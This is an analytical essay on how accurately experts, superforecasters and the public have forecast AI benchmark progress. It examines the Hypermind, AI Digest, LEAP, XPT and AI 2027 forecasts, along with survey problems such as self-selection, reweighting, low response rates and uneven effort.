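One of the first contests on benchmark scores began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform. The forecasts covered the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best known benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the XPT also included.

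The forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% in 2022, and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt, who had also expected slower progress, then published personal forecasts for 2023, which did well. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt about level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters. This order is close to a ranking from most to least bullish. Metaculus expected slightly faster progress than Steinhardt, and both XPT groups expected slower progress than Metaculus.

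The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt had no outcomes to compare its groups against and used Metaculus's 2023 forecasts for 2024 instead. A result should have a 5% chance of exceeding a group's 95th percentile. For MATH, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the figures were 50% and 30%. Because Metaculus was more bullish than both groups, the less bearish group, the experts, was likely to look better in this comparison.

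Knowledge of recent news also contributed to the gap between the XPT groups on MATH. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to about 50%. In the XPT's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, so they had probably missed the news or run out of time to use it. Steinhardt acknowledged that the experts may have done better just because they had heard about Minerva in time, which is a different advantage from understanding where AI is heading.

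A reader who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT reported skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. If others who knew the score early had answered, their group would have won because of inside information.

Steinhardt also pointed out that the personal forecasts covered only two questions. Two questions that both depend on language models are not enough to tell whether a forecaster understands AI progress or happened to expect the right amount of it.

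### A survey with misses in both directions

A lean toward high or low forecasts helps less when some results come in above the forecasts and others below. This happened in a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results. Most participants worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

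| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
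| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was too low by 6.6 points on average, and the typical miss was about 12 points. This lean toward low forecasts accounts for only 28% of the average squared error. Most of the rest comes from forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench.

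Some participants expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies were working hard to improve on it and because scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right, but the score didn't reach 81%. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. The two errors were in opposite directions, so moving every forecast up or down wouldn't have fixed both.

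Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well on the five benchmarks. The later-than-2030 group had a slightly better mean score (0.059 against −0.014, where higher is better), but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.39). A sizeable gap could go undetected with only five questions, but the result does show that being more optimistic improves scores little when the median forecast is already about right.

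In the survey, the lean also varied with the question and with when people answered, which is a reason not to treat it as a fixed trait. Participants underestimated AI revenue by nearly half but overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. If experts had answered a week before that announcement and superforecasters a week after, the organisers could easily have mistaken the effect of the news for a difference between the groups.

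### LEAP forecasts that AI overtook

The first LEAP forecasts came just before a burst of progress, and AI soon passed several of them. The most striking cases were in mathematics and programming:

| Question | Median forecasts in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Experts 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
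| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040; other groups similar | AI solution published on September 8, 2026 |

On FrontierMath, the experts' forecasts were closer than the public's, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI reached that score about four years before then.

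Accounts differ on the LiveCodeBench Pro result. LEAP's fourth survey ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. On a set that size, 53% would be eight problems, so the two figures may be only three problems apart. They probably refer to different models or to different versions of the test, whose problems change every quarter.

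Either figure is more than twice the experts' median for 2026. But with only 15 problems, each additional solution raises the score by almost seven points. According to the same reader, the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before, which is real progress but less than the jump in the headline score suggests.

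The Millennium Prize question hardly helps to compare the groups, even though it produced the biggest surprise. LEAP put it to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. All three groups gave largely similar answers, so they will get similar scores whatever happens. The disagreement was within the groups, with a quarter of the experts giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

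AI-assisted work has since produced solutions to several of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The article adds that nobody had claimed the money by December and that OpenAI did not intend to seek it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem* (Scott, 2026) reports that Claude has received credit for one of these solutions.

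All the LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken were too slow, but forecasts that are too slow can be identified sooner than those that are too fast. AI can overtake a forecast for 2030 in 2026, whereas nobody can show that such a forecast was too fast until 2030 is over. Benchmarks also tend to reward optimists over long periods. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems often max out leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and a forecast of 95% can be at most five points too low.

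### Questions on which superforecasters expect more

Experts usually expect faster progress than superforecasters, but not always. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2040, the superforecasters' median forecast was 45%, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

Two more reversals occurred on questions about AI capabilities. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In an earlier survey, superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench in 2028, sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*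 objects to calling them "bullish" on that basis. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters by July 2026, so even the earliest forecast may have been too late.

Experts usually expect faster progress than superforecasters, so the questions on which superforecasters expect faster progress help separate a lean from skill. If superforecasters win those questions and experts win the rest, then both groups are winning by expecting more progress. If experts do well even where they expect less, they probably know something about the particular technology.

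The public doesn't have a consistent lean either. It expected slower progress than the experts on FrontierMath, but it gave "rapid" overall AI progress by 2030 a 26% chance, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. The public's measured lean could therefore depend on whether the comparison uses a few general questions or benchmarks.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared many groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

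There is plenty of evidence that forecasts were too slow. Most LEAP participants expected AI systems to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but the systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecasts were faster than most, but two of his five formal ones still missed, both by being too slow.

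The comparison is weak as a ranking of skill, though. Todd didn't apply one scoring rule to all the groups, and the groups hadn't all answered the same questions. More importantly, ranking the groups by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how fast they expected AI to progress. Because AI progressed faster than almost everyone forecast, the two rankings would be similar even if no group could tell one advance from another.

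The ranking also depends on which experts Todd counts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Nine months later, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance of such a solution by 2040, and the public gave roughly the same. The two surveys asked different questions, and LEAP's respondents had more recent news to go on. Still, the largest sample of AI researchers gave one of the slowest forecasts in the comparison for the achievement that surprised people most.

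Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This verdict is rather generous to the leaders, since the upper end of that range is three times as long as they promised.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four overestimated AI, including the predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, while Todd relied heavily on surveys, so neither collection can show whether forecasts of AI in general are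 too fast or too slow.

Todd got one thing right that a simple lean towards fast progress would not predict. Todd expected rapid gains in AI capability but no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This shows discrimination, but most other forecasters agreed, so it doesn't set Todd apart.

### The pace of AI 2027

Todd rates *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, as one of the most accurate forecasts. In it, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, assessed their own scenario by estimating how fast each measure had moved relative to what they predicted. If progress predicted to take six months takes 12, the pace is 50%.

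In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary analysis, and Todd later cited a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario was therefore too fast, while most forecasts in Todd's comparison were too slow.

Other forecasts are easier to compare when they are also expressed as a pace. In mid-2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, about five and a half years later. AI passed that score in 15 months or less, more than four times as fast as the experts expected. The experts' error on that one question was much larger than the scenario's overall error, but the question was chosen because AI did so well on it, while the scenario's error is an average over many measures.

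A single overall pace measures the scenario's lean. Its discrimination depends on the differences between measures, and these were large:

- *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, and the best result was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

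The average also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the measures. Grouping the predictions by category gives a pace of 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they prefer the lower figures, even though the higher ones would make their predictions look better.

For one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, even the prediction is open to dispute. That length was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central trajectory from their model. The published curve is the fairer one to grade because readers saw it in 2025, though the corrected one is better evidence about the model.

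*AI 2027* is also hard to compare with the survey groups because it tells one story instead of giving probabilities. Todd describes that story as the most likely course of events, not a median. Calculating a Brier score would require the authors' probability for each event.

### Knowledge of the trend, or one lucky bet?

So experts may have beaten superforecasters on AI benchmarks because they knew more, or because they tended to predict fast progress and progress happened to be fast.

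One argument for treating the lean as knowledge is that many decision makers most want to know the overall pace of AI. A government deciding how soon to prepare gains little from a group that ranks ten advances perfectly but expects each of them ten years too late. There were also good reasons to expect fast progress. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of improvement, including larger training runs and longer reasoning, would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. Expecting the trend to slow is also a lean, and someone who discounts every claim about AI as hype applies it to every question.

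Forecasters can also learn to judge the trend better. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd had also failed to allow for how quickly benchmark scores can climb from a low base. After correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts. But a forecaster who knows that AI is moving fast can still misjudge how fast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of AI's performance on software tasks that already looked too cautious by early March.

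A group's many correct forecasts may be luck, because they can all follow from one belief. Suppose a group that understands the trend always gets its direction right, while a group that is guessing gets it right half the time. Before the contest, an observer thinks the experts are equally likely to understand the trend or to be guessing. If AI then moves fast, as the experts expected, the observer should raise the chance that they understand the trend from 50% to 67%. The increase is the same whether the contest had ten questions or a hundred, because they all tested the same belief.

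Experts may also expect fast progress in their own field whether or not it is coming, because people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it. The XPT's climate experts, for example, were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

So far, the groups that expected faster progress have usually been closer to the truth on AI benchmarks since 2021, and AI experts have usually been among them. None of these contests shows that experts are better at telling which advances will come.

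### Data that would separate the two

More questions about the same burst of progress won't settle the matter. Four kinds of data would help much more.

Forecasts from periods when AI's pace changes would be the most useful. In the example above, a group that correctly predicted the direction in four separate periods would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 94%. At least one of those periods would have to be slow, because otherwise a group that always expects fast progress would also pass. LEAP's repeated surveys could provide this evidence by showing whether experts lower their forecasts before a slowdown or only after it.

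Organisers could also ask which of two advances will come first. A general lean doesn't help with such questions. Suppose they took one advance that happens and one that doesn't from the ten-question example, and asked each group how likely each was to be the one that happens. Group A gave both 70%, so it can only give each a 50% chance. Group B gave them 40% and 10%, so if it treats them as independent, it should give the correct one 86%. B would get a Brier score of 0.02 and A would get 0.25, regardless of how fast AI was advancing overall.

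Analysts could use past questions to correct each group's lean on new ones. They would estimate how much a group had overestimated or underestimated progress in one year, adjust its forecasts for the next year by that amount, and rescore them. If the experts' lead disappeared, it had probably come from the lean. If the corrected forecasts did worse than the originals, the lean wasn't stable enough to be worth correcting.

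Finally, forecasters could publish their reasons in advance, as Steinhardt did. A forecaster who gets the number right for the wrong reasons has probably been lucky. Steinhardt listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. The actual gain was about 18 points. Many of the listed sources had contributed, but Steinhardt had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. LEAP has collected 1.7 million words of explanations from its first three surveys, so analysts could check whether the experts who expected fast progress also identified what would cause it.

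## Surveys and panels: who takes part and how hard they work

Following groups through periods of fast and slow AI progress can separate skill from a tendency to predict fast or slow progress, but only for the people who answer the surveys. Most AI experts on an organiser's list never take part, while nearly all the superforecasters do. Those who take part also spend very different amounts of time on their forecasts. So one group can beat another because of who joined or how hard they tried.

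### How LEAP recruited its panel

Murphy and colleagues began by listing people in four communities:

- **Computer scientists:** the 200 most-cited authors of AI papers since 2012, another 100 highly cited people at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of top-rated papers at two big machine-learning conferences.
- **Economists:** the most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
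- **Industry staff:** contributors to leading AI models, and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Policy specialists:** up to five randomly chosen researchers from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

These first lists held 1,773 people. Too few of them joined, so the organisers added more authors and company staff, professors from top-ranked departments, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. That brought the total to 4,013. At think tanks where no more than 10% had responded, they invited up to 20 more researchers. The extra invitations raised the number of participants, but the panel still lacked the views of people who had ignored the first invitation.

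The organisers also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. This was a sensible precaution, since people otherwise tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

Finding superforecasters was much easier, because the company Good Judgment keeps a list of them. For the public sample, the organisers invited about 2,600 people who had already taken part in demanding research projects lasting several weeks. They later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree.

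| Group | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy specialists | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four expert groups | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | About 60 | About 90% |
| Public | More than 2,600 | About 1,400 | Under 54% |

The experts in this table add up to 280, but LEAP's panel has 339. Both figures count people who completed at least one survey, and Murphy and colleagues don't explain the difference. The other 59 are probably mostly referrals, who weren't on the lists. That would mean about a third of the 172 people referred had joined, which is plausible for people whose colleagues had recommended them. The organisers also moved some experts to a different category when they enrolled, but that can't change the total. Even if all 339 had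 come from the lists, only 8.4% of the people on them would have taken part.

LEAP did well compared with similar projects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public in a survey about growth and jobs. About 2,200 invitations to industry staff, including some duplicates, produced a sample of 27.

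### How self-selection can decide the winner

Suppose AI researchers as a whole are as accurate as superforecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.20, but half of the researchers score 0.15 and the other half 0.25. If the more accurate half are three times as likely to join a panel, its experts will average 0.175 and appear to beat the superforecasters. They will average 0.225 and appear to lose if the less accurate half are three times as likely to join instead.

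Asking the same people more questions doesn't help, and neither does recruiting a larger panel in the same way. Both make the estimate of the panel's accuracy more precise, which makes the wrong conclusion about researchers in general look more certain.

It is unclear whether this bias makes a panel of AI experts better or worse at forecasting than AI experts in general. Someone who agrees to fill in a survey every month probably enjoys forecasting and may be better at it than most colleagues. But the people closest to the newest AI systems may be too busy or unwilling to take part. Of the people LEAP invited, 18% worked at a top AI lab, but only 8% of the respondents to its first survey did.

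Some panel members skip questions on which they have inside information. This stops experts from winning just by knowing an unpublished result. But it also removes the forecasts of the people who know most about a question, so the expert group may look less knowledgeable than it is.

People's expectations can also affect whether they take part. Suppose half of a profession gives a set of advances an 80% chance and the other half gives it 40%. If the first half are three times as likely to reply, the survey average will be 70% instead of 60%. In a period of fast progress, the panel will then look more accurate than the profession it came from.

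Experts disagree so much with one another that a group's average could depend more on which of its members replied than on their profession. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

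### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters often deal with uneven response by giving some people's answers more weight than others. In the simplest case,

Weight = share of the target population / share of the respondents

Murphy and colleagues found, for example, that 14% of the people on their first lists had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of the respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Their definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety. If the responses were weighted on this characteristic alone, each affiliated respondent would get a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else would get 86/72, or about 1.19.

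Suppose affiliated experts give an event a 40% chance on average and the others give it 20%. The unweighted average is 25.6%. Reweighting lowers it to 22.8%, which is what a survey of everyone on the lists would have found, assuming the respondents in each group are typical of that group.

LEAP uses a method called raking to adjust for eight characteristics: effective altruism, age, gender, continent, education, years of experience, work at a top AI lab, and category of expertise (the four categories count equally). The analyst changes the weights until the respondents match the target on one characteristic, does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all eight roughly match.

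| Characteristic | Target | Respondents | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

The weights made little difference to the forecasts. In each of the first three surveys, the median effect on the experts' medians was zero. The largest change was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts. This is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists, for example, doesn't explain LEAP's headline results.

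But reweighting works only if the people who answered resemble the people with the same characteristics who didn't. Suppose that among the experts without ties to effective altruism, half would say 10% and half would say 30%. If the second half are twice as likely to answer, the average among those who answer will be 23.3% instead of 20%. Giving them all a weight of 1.19 leaves that average unchanged. The organisers would have to adjust for whatever made the second half more likely to answer. That might be enthusiasm for AI, and they have no measure of it for people who never replied.

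Reweighting is riskiest for groups in which few people answered. LEAP's weights roughly double the influence of staff at top AI labs, so the few who took part stand in for many who didn't. If those few are unusually sceptical of their employers or loyal to them, reweighting will magnify the error.

The targets also come from the first set of lists, so even a perfect adjustment would make the sample represent only those 1,773 people, not everyone who might count as an AI expert. Murphy and colleagues ran their significance tests between groups on unweighted forecasts. This probably didn't matter much, since the weights changed so little, but a study of accuracy should use the same weights for its main result and its test.

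LEAP's public sample has a similar limitation, because people who volunteer for weeks of research are more interested than the average American. LEAP reweights the sample to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but that can't correct for the difference in interest. If LEAP's experts beat its public sample, they would probably beat a random sample of the public by more.

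### What a 7% response can tell us

Suppose 7% of a population answers a survey and gives an event a 30% chance on average. With no assumptions about the other 93%, they could all believe 0% or all believe 100%. The population's average must therefore lie between

0.07 × 30% + 0.93 × 0% = 2.1%

and

0.07 × 30% + 0.93 × 100% = 95.1%

When 90% respond, as among LEAP's superforecasters, the same calculation gives a range from 27% to 37%. We can therefore learn a great deal from LEAP about what the superforecasters on its list believe, but any conclusion about the experts on its lists depends on assumptions about the ones who didn't answer.

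The experts who ignored LEAP are very unlikely to all be certain of the same thing. If we assume that their average forecast is within 10 points of the respondents' average, the range for the population's average narrows to between 21% and 39%. That range is more useful, but nothing in the survey can confirm the assumption. Missing answers make Brier scores uncertain too. If the 7% who answered have an average score of 0.20, the population's average score could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.94.

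How much it matters who takes part depends on what the comparison is for. A government that plans to consult LEAP's panel needs to know how accurate the panel is, and can ignore the people who declined to join. A government that plans to appoint other AI researchers to an advisory board needs to know whether the panel is typical of them. The claim that AI researchers forecast worse than superforecasters is about the whole profession, so it needs the strongest assumptions.

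Organisers could narrow the range by offering a random sample of, say, 100 non-respondents a large fee to answer a survey cut to three questions. If 60 answered and their average was 25%, the average for all non-respondents would be between 15% and 55%. The average for the whole population would be between 16% and 53%, ignoring the sampling error from asking only 100 people. Those 60 answers would narrow the range more than answers from another 60 volunteers on the original lists.

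### The large surveys of AI authors

Other surveys have tried to reach AI researchers more broadly by writing to everyone who published at certain leading conferences. The 2017 survey paper had 352 respondents, 21% of the people contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reported on a later survey with 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted.

These surveys cover working researchers who would not make a list of the 200 most-cited authors. They also had higher response rates than LEAP, perhaps because participants had to fill in only one questionnaire rather than monthly surveys for years. But a large number of respondents doesn't make up for a low response rate. If 15% of researchers respond and their forecasts average 30%, the average for all researchers could be anywhere from 4.5% to 89.5%, whether 28 people responded or 2,778.

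According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents to the 2017 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't reply, and such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. An earlier survey found that experts in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more worried about harm from AI. On LEAP, the differences in seniority were small. Half the respondents had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who joined averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited.

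The author surveys have other weaknesses as tests of accuracy. Respondents were paid the same however well they forecast, and some milestones are hard to resolve because their descriptions are ambiguous. LEAP sets its resolution criteria in advance and offers prizes for accuracy. The author surveys are therefore better for learning what the field expects, while LEAP should be better for learning how well its panel forecasts.

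### How long people spend on a LEAP survey

Each LEAP survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers tell experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes of work. The groups respond to this very differently:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Payment per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Payment per hour at the median time | $227 | $56 | $17 |

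Superforecasters work twice as long as experts for half the money, so the payments can't explain the extra time. More likely they enjoy forecasting, care about their reputations as forecasters, or have learned from years of tournaments that looking things up helps. Practice probably also lets them do more in each minute, since they don't have to work out what a 25th percentile is or how to start from a base rate.

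Superforecasters also write longer explanations than experts. 47% of their explanations run to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', and 23% run to more than 200 words, compared with 8%. Length is a poor measure of thought, though, since a specialist may need only one sentence to give the decisive reason.

The times are also underestimates, because the survey's timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to research a forecast. If superforecasters do more of their research in other windows, the real difference in effort is larger than the table shows.

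Murphy and colleagues dropped people for low effort only if they averaged both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. They required both because someone who skips questions for fear of using inside information will also finish quickly. The rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public. The rule is lenient, since someone who averages 14 minutes and 11 words stays in.

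The organisers also corrected some careless answers. The FrontierMath record was already 19% and could not fall, so they raised any lower forecast of a future record to 19%. This makes sense for a study of what people believe, but in a contest it helps whichever group makes more such mistakes. However, LEAP's checks for impossible or inconsistent answers changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts.

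Low effort could explain why the public usually expects slower AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues checked this with 832 members of the public who had earlier answered 24 short-run questions on subjects such as temperatures and share prices. They split these people into two equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' answers to 68 of LEAP's forecasts about AI. The groups didn't differ significantly on half of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% of them and more on 22%. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to push the public's forecasts consistently in one direction. But nearly everyone in the sample was an experienced volunteer, so the check can't show how people who didn't care would have answered.

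### Is effort a confound or part of the skill?

Suppose LEAP's superforecasters turn out to be more accurate than its experts, but only because they worked twice as long. The reason matters little to a decision maker who will consult the same panel on the same terms, because willingness to spend 90 minutes on six questions is part of what makes a forecaster useful.

This objection is serious if the aim is to learn whether expertise helps, because the experts' knowledge might have helped more than the superforecasters' general skill if both groups had worked for 90 minutes. It also matters to anyone who could change the terms of participation, because experts who are paid more or given fewer questions might outperform the superforecasters.

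Organisers could simply give everyone exactly 45 minutes, but that would stop superforecasters from working in the way that made them successful. It also couldn't force experts to use the whole 45 minutes. Preparation would still differ too, because a researcher who has followed AI benchmarks all year has done hours of relevant work before the survey starts.

Alternatively, researchers can let people take as long as they like, record the time, and adjust for it afterwards. Suppose superforecasters' Brier scores are 0.03 better than experts', and each doubling of time improves a score by 0.01. Superforecasters take about twice as long as experts, so the extra time would account for a third of their lead.

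It is hard to estimate how much doubling the time spent on a question improves accuracy, because people choose how long to spend. Those who spend longer may be more conscientious in other ways, or they may find the question confusing. The two groups may also need different amounts of time. An expert who already knows the latest FrontierMath score can answer in two minutes, while a superforecaster may need ten to look it up. An analyst who compares people with equal times would therefore be matching well-informed experts with hasty superforecasters.

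Measuring time is still worthwhile, because it is easy and doesn't interfere with anyone's forecasts. But a better test would offer a randomly chosen half of each group a larger fee for a longer session. Comparing the two halves would show how much extra effort improves that group's accuracy. If experts improved a lot and superforecasters hardly at all, effort would explain much of the superforecasters' lead. If neither group improved, the organisers could disregard the 46-minute difference between the groups.

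LEAP reduces the value of extra research by giving everyone background information and past data for each question. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes people's forecasts less independent. The shared information can also pass on mistakes. LEAP's question about the share of US work hours that would involve generative AI gave 2% as the figure so far. A revised version of the same source put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who had spent an hour checking might have found a better starting point, but most people probably began from 2%.

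### The XPT's recruits

The XPT's 80 experts consisted of 32 AI experts, 15 generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. Many of them came from the same social circles. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

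So the tournament partly compared people inside one intellectual community with people outside it. That community was talking about rapid progress in AI well before 2022, and its members might have expected high benchmark scores for that reason, whether or not they were AI researchers. An analyst could check by comparing AI experts who had been to a meetup with those who hadn't, but splitting 32 experts in two would leave very small groups. Only about eight superforecasters (9% of 89) had been to one, so looking at them wouldn't help much either.

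Effort in the XPT was also uneven. One biology expert just went along with other people's forecasts on AI. The clearest difference between the groups was in their dropout rates, which were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that superforecasters already saw themselves as people who spend a lot of time on forecasting tournaments, while joining one was a more unusual choice for an expert with a demanding job. The experts who joined may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox choices, and many of them seem to have changed their minds later.

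Dropout can improve a group's score without improving anyone's forecasts. Suppose half of a group is diligent and would score 0.15, while the other half is rushed and would score 0.25. The group's average is 0.20, but it becomes 0.15 if everyone in the rushed half leaves. With half of the experts leaving and only a fifth of the superforecasters, this effect could be much larger for the experts. Dropout could also make the experts' score worse, if the best experts left because they had more pressing work.

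LEAP's design avoids some of these problems. Its surveys are short, it pays for each one separately, and it asks everyone to answer all or nearly all the questions. Some people still drop out. LEAP's second survey had 277 experts, so at least 18% of the 339 on the panel skipped it. Between the second and third surveys, completions fell by 1.7% among economists, 3.5% among superforecasters and 7.2% among policy specialists.

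The panel has held up fairly well since then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. No more than 399 can have completed the first, so at least 66% of them also completed the eighth. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a ninth survey, which finished in June. If LEAP's accuracy results cover only the people who stayed for years, the organisers should also score the early forecasts of everyone who left. Those forecasts will resolve on the same dates, so leaving them out would needlessly discard evidence.

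### Expertise in the subject of the question

People labelled "experts" can also differ widely in relevant knowledge. To find highly cited computer scientists, LEAP searched a list of research topics that included machine learning for mineral prospecting, earthquake warnings and forecasts of sunshine. Someone could lead one of those fields without having followed language models. LEAP's questions range just as widely, from mathematics benchmarks to drug sales, and few people know a lot about both.

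The best evidence that this matters comes from outside AI. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends in areas such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The teams saw past data and forecast each of the next 12 months. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, six months later, had 120.

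On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But teams tended to do better on subjects where they had scientific expertise. Comparing only the overall averages for social scientists and the public would have hidden this, because most of the averaged forecasts came from people working outside their specialism.

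This wasn't an experiment, so expertise may not have caused the difference. Teams who forecast in their own field may have been more interested and worked harder. The more accurate teams also tended to use simpler models and base their forecasts on past data, and researchers who know a subject may be more likely to do both. Even so, the result suggests that when experts tie with another group, the specialists among the experts could still have an advantage.

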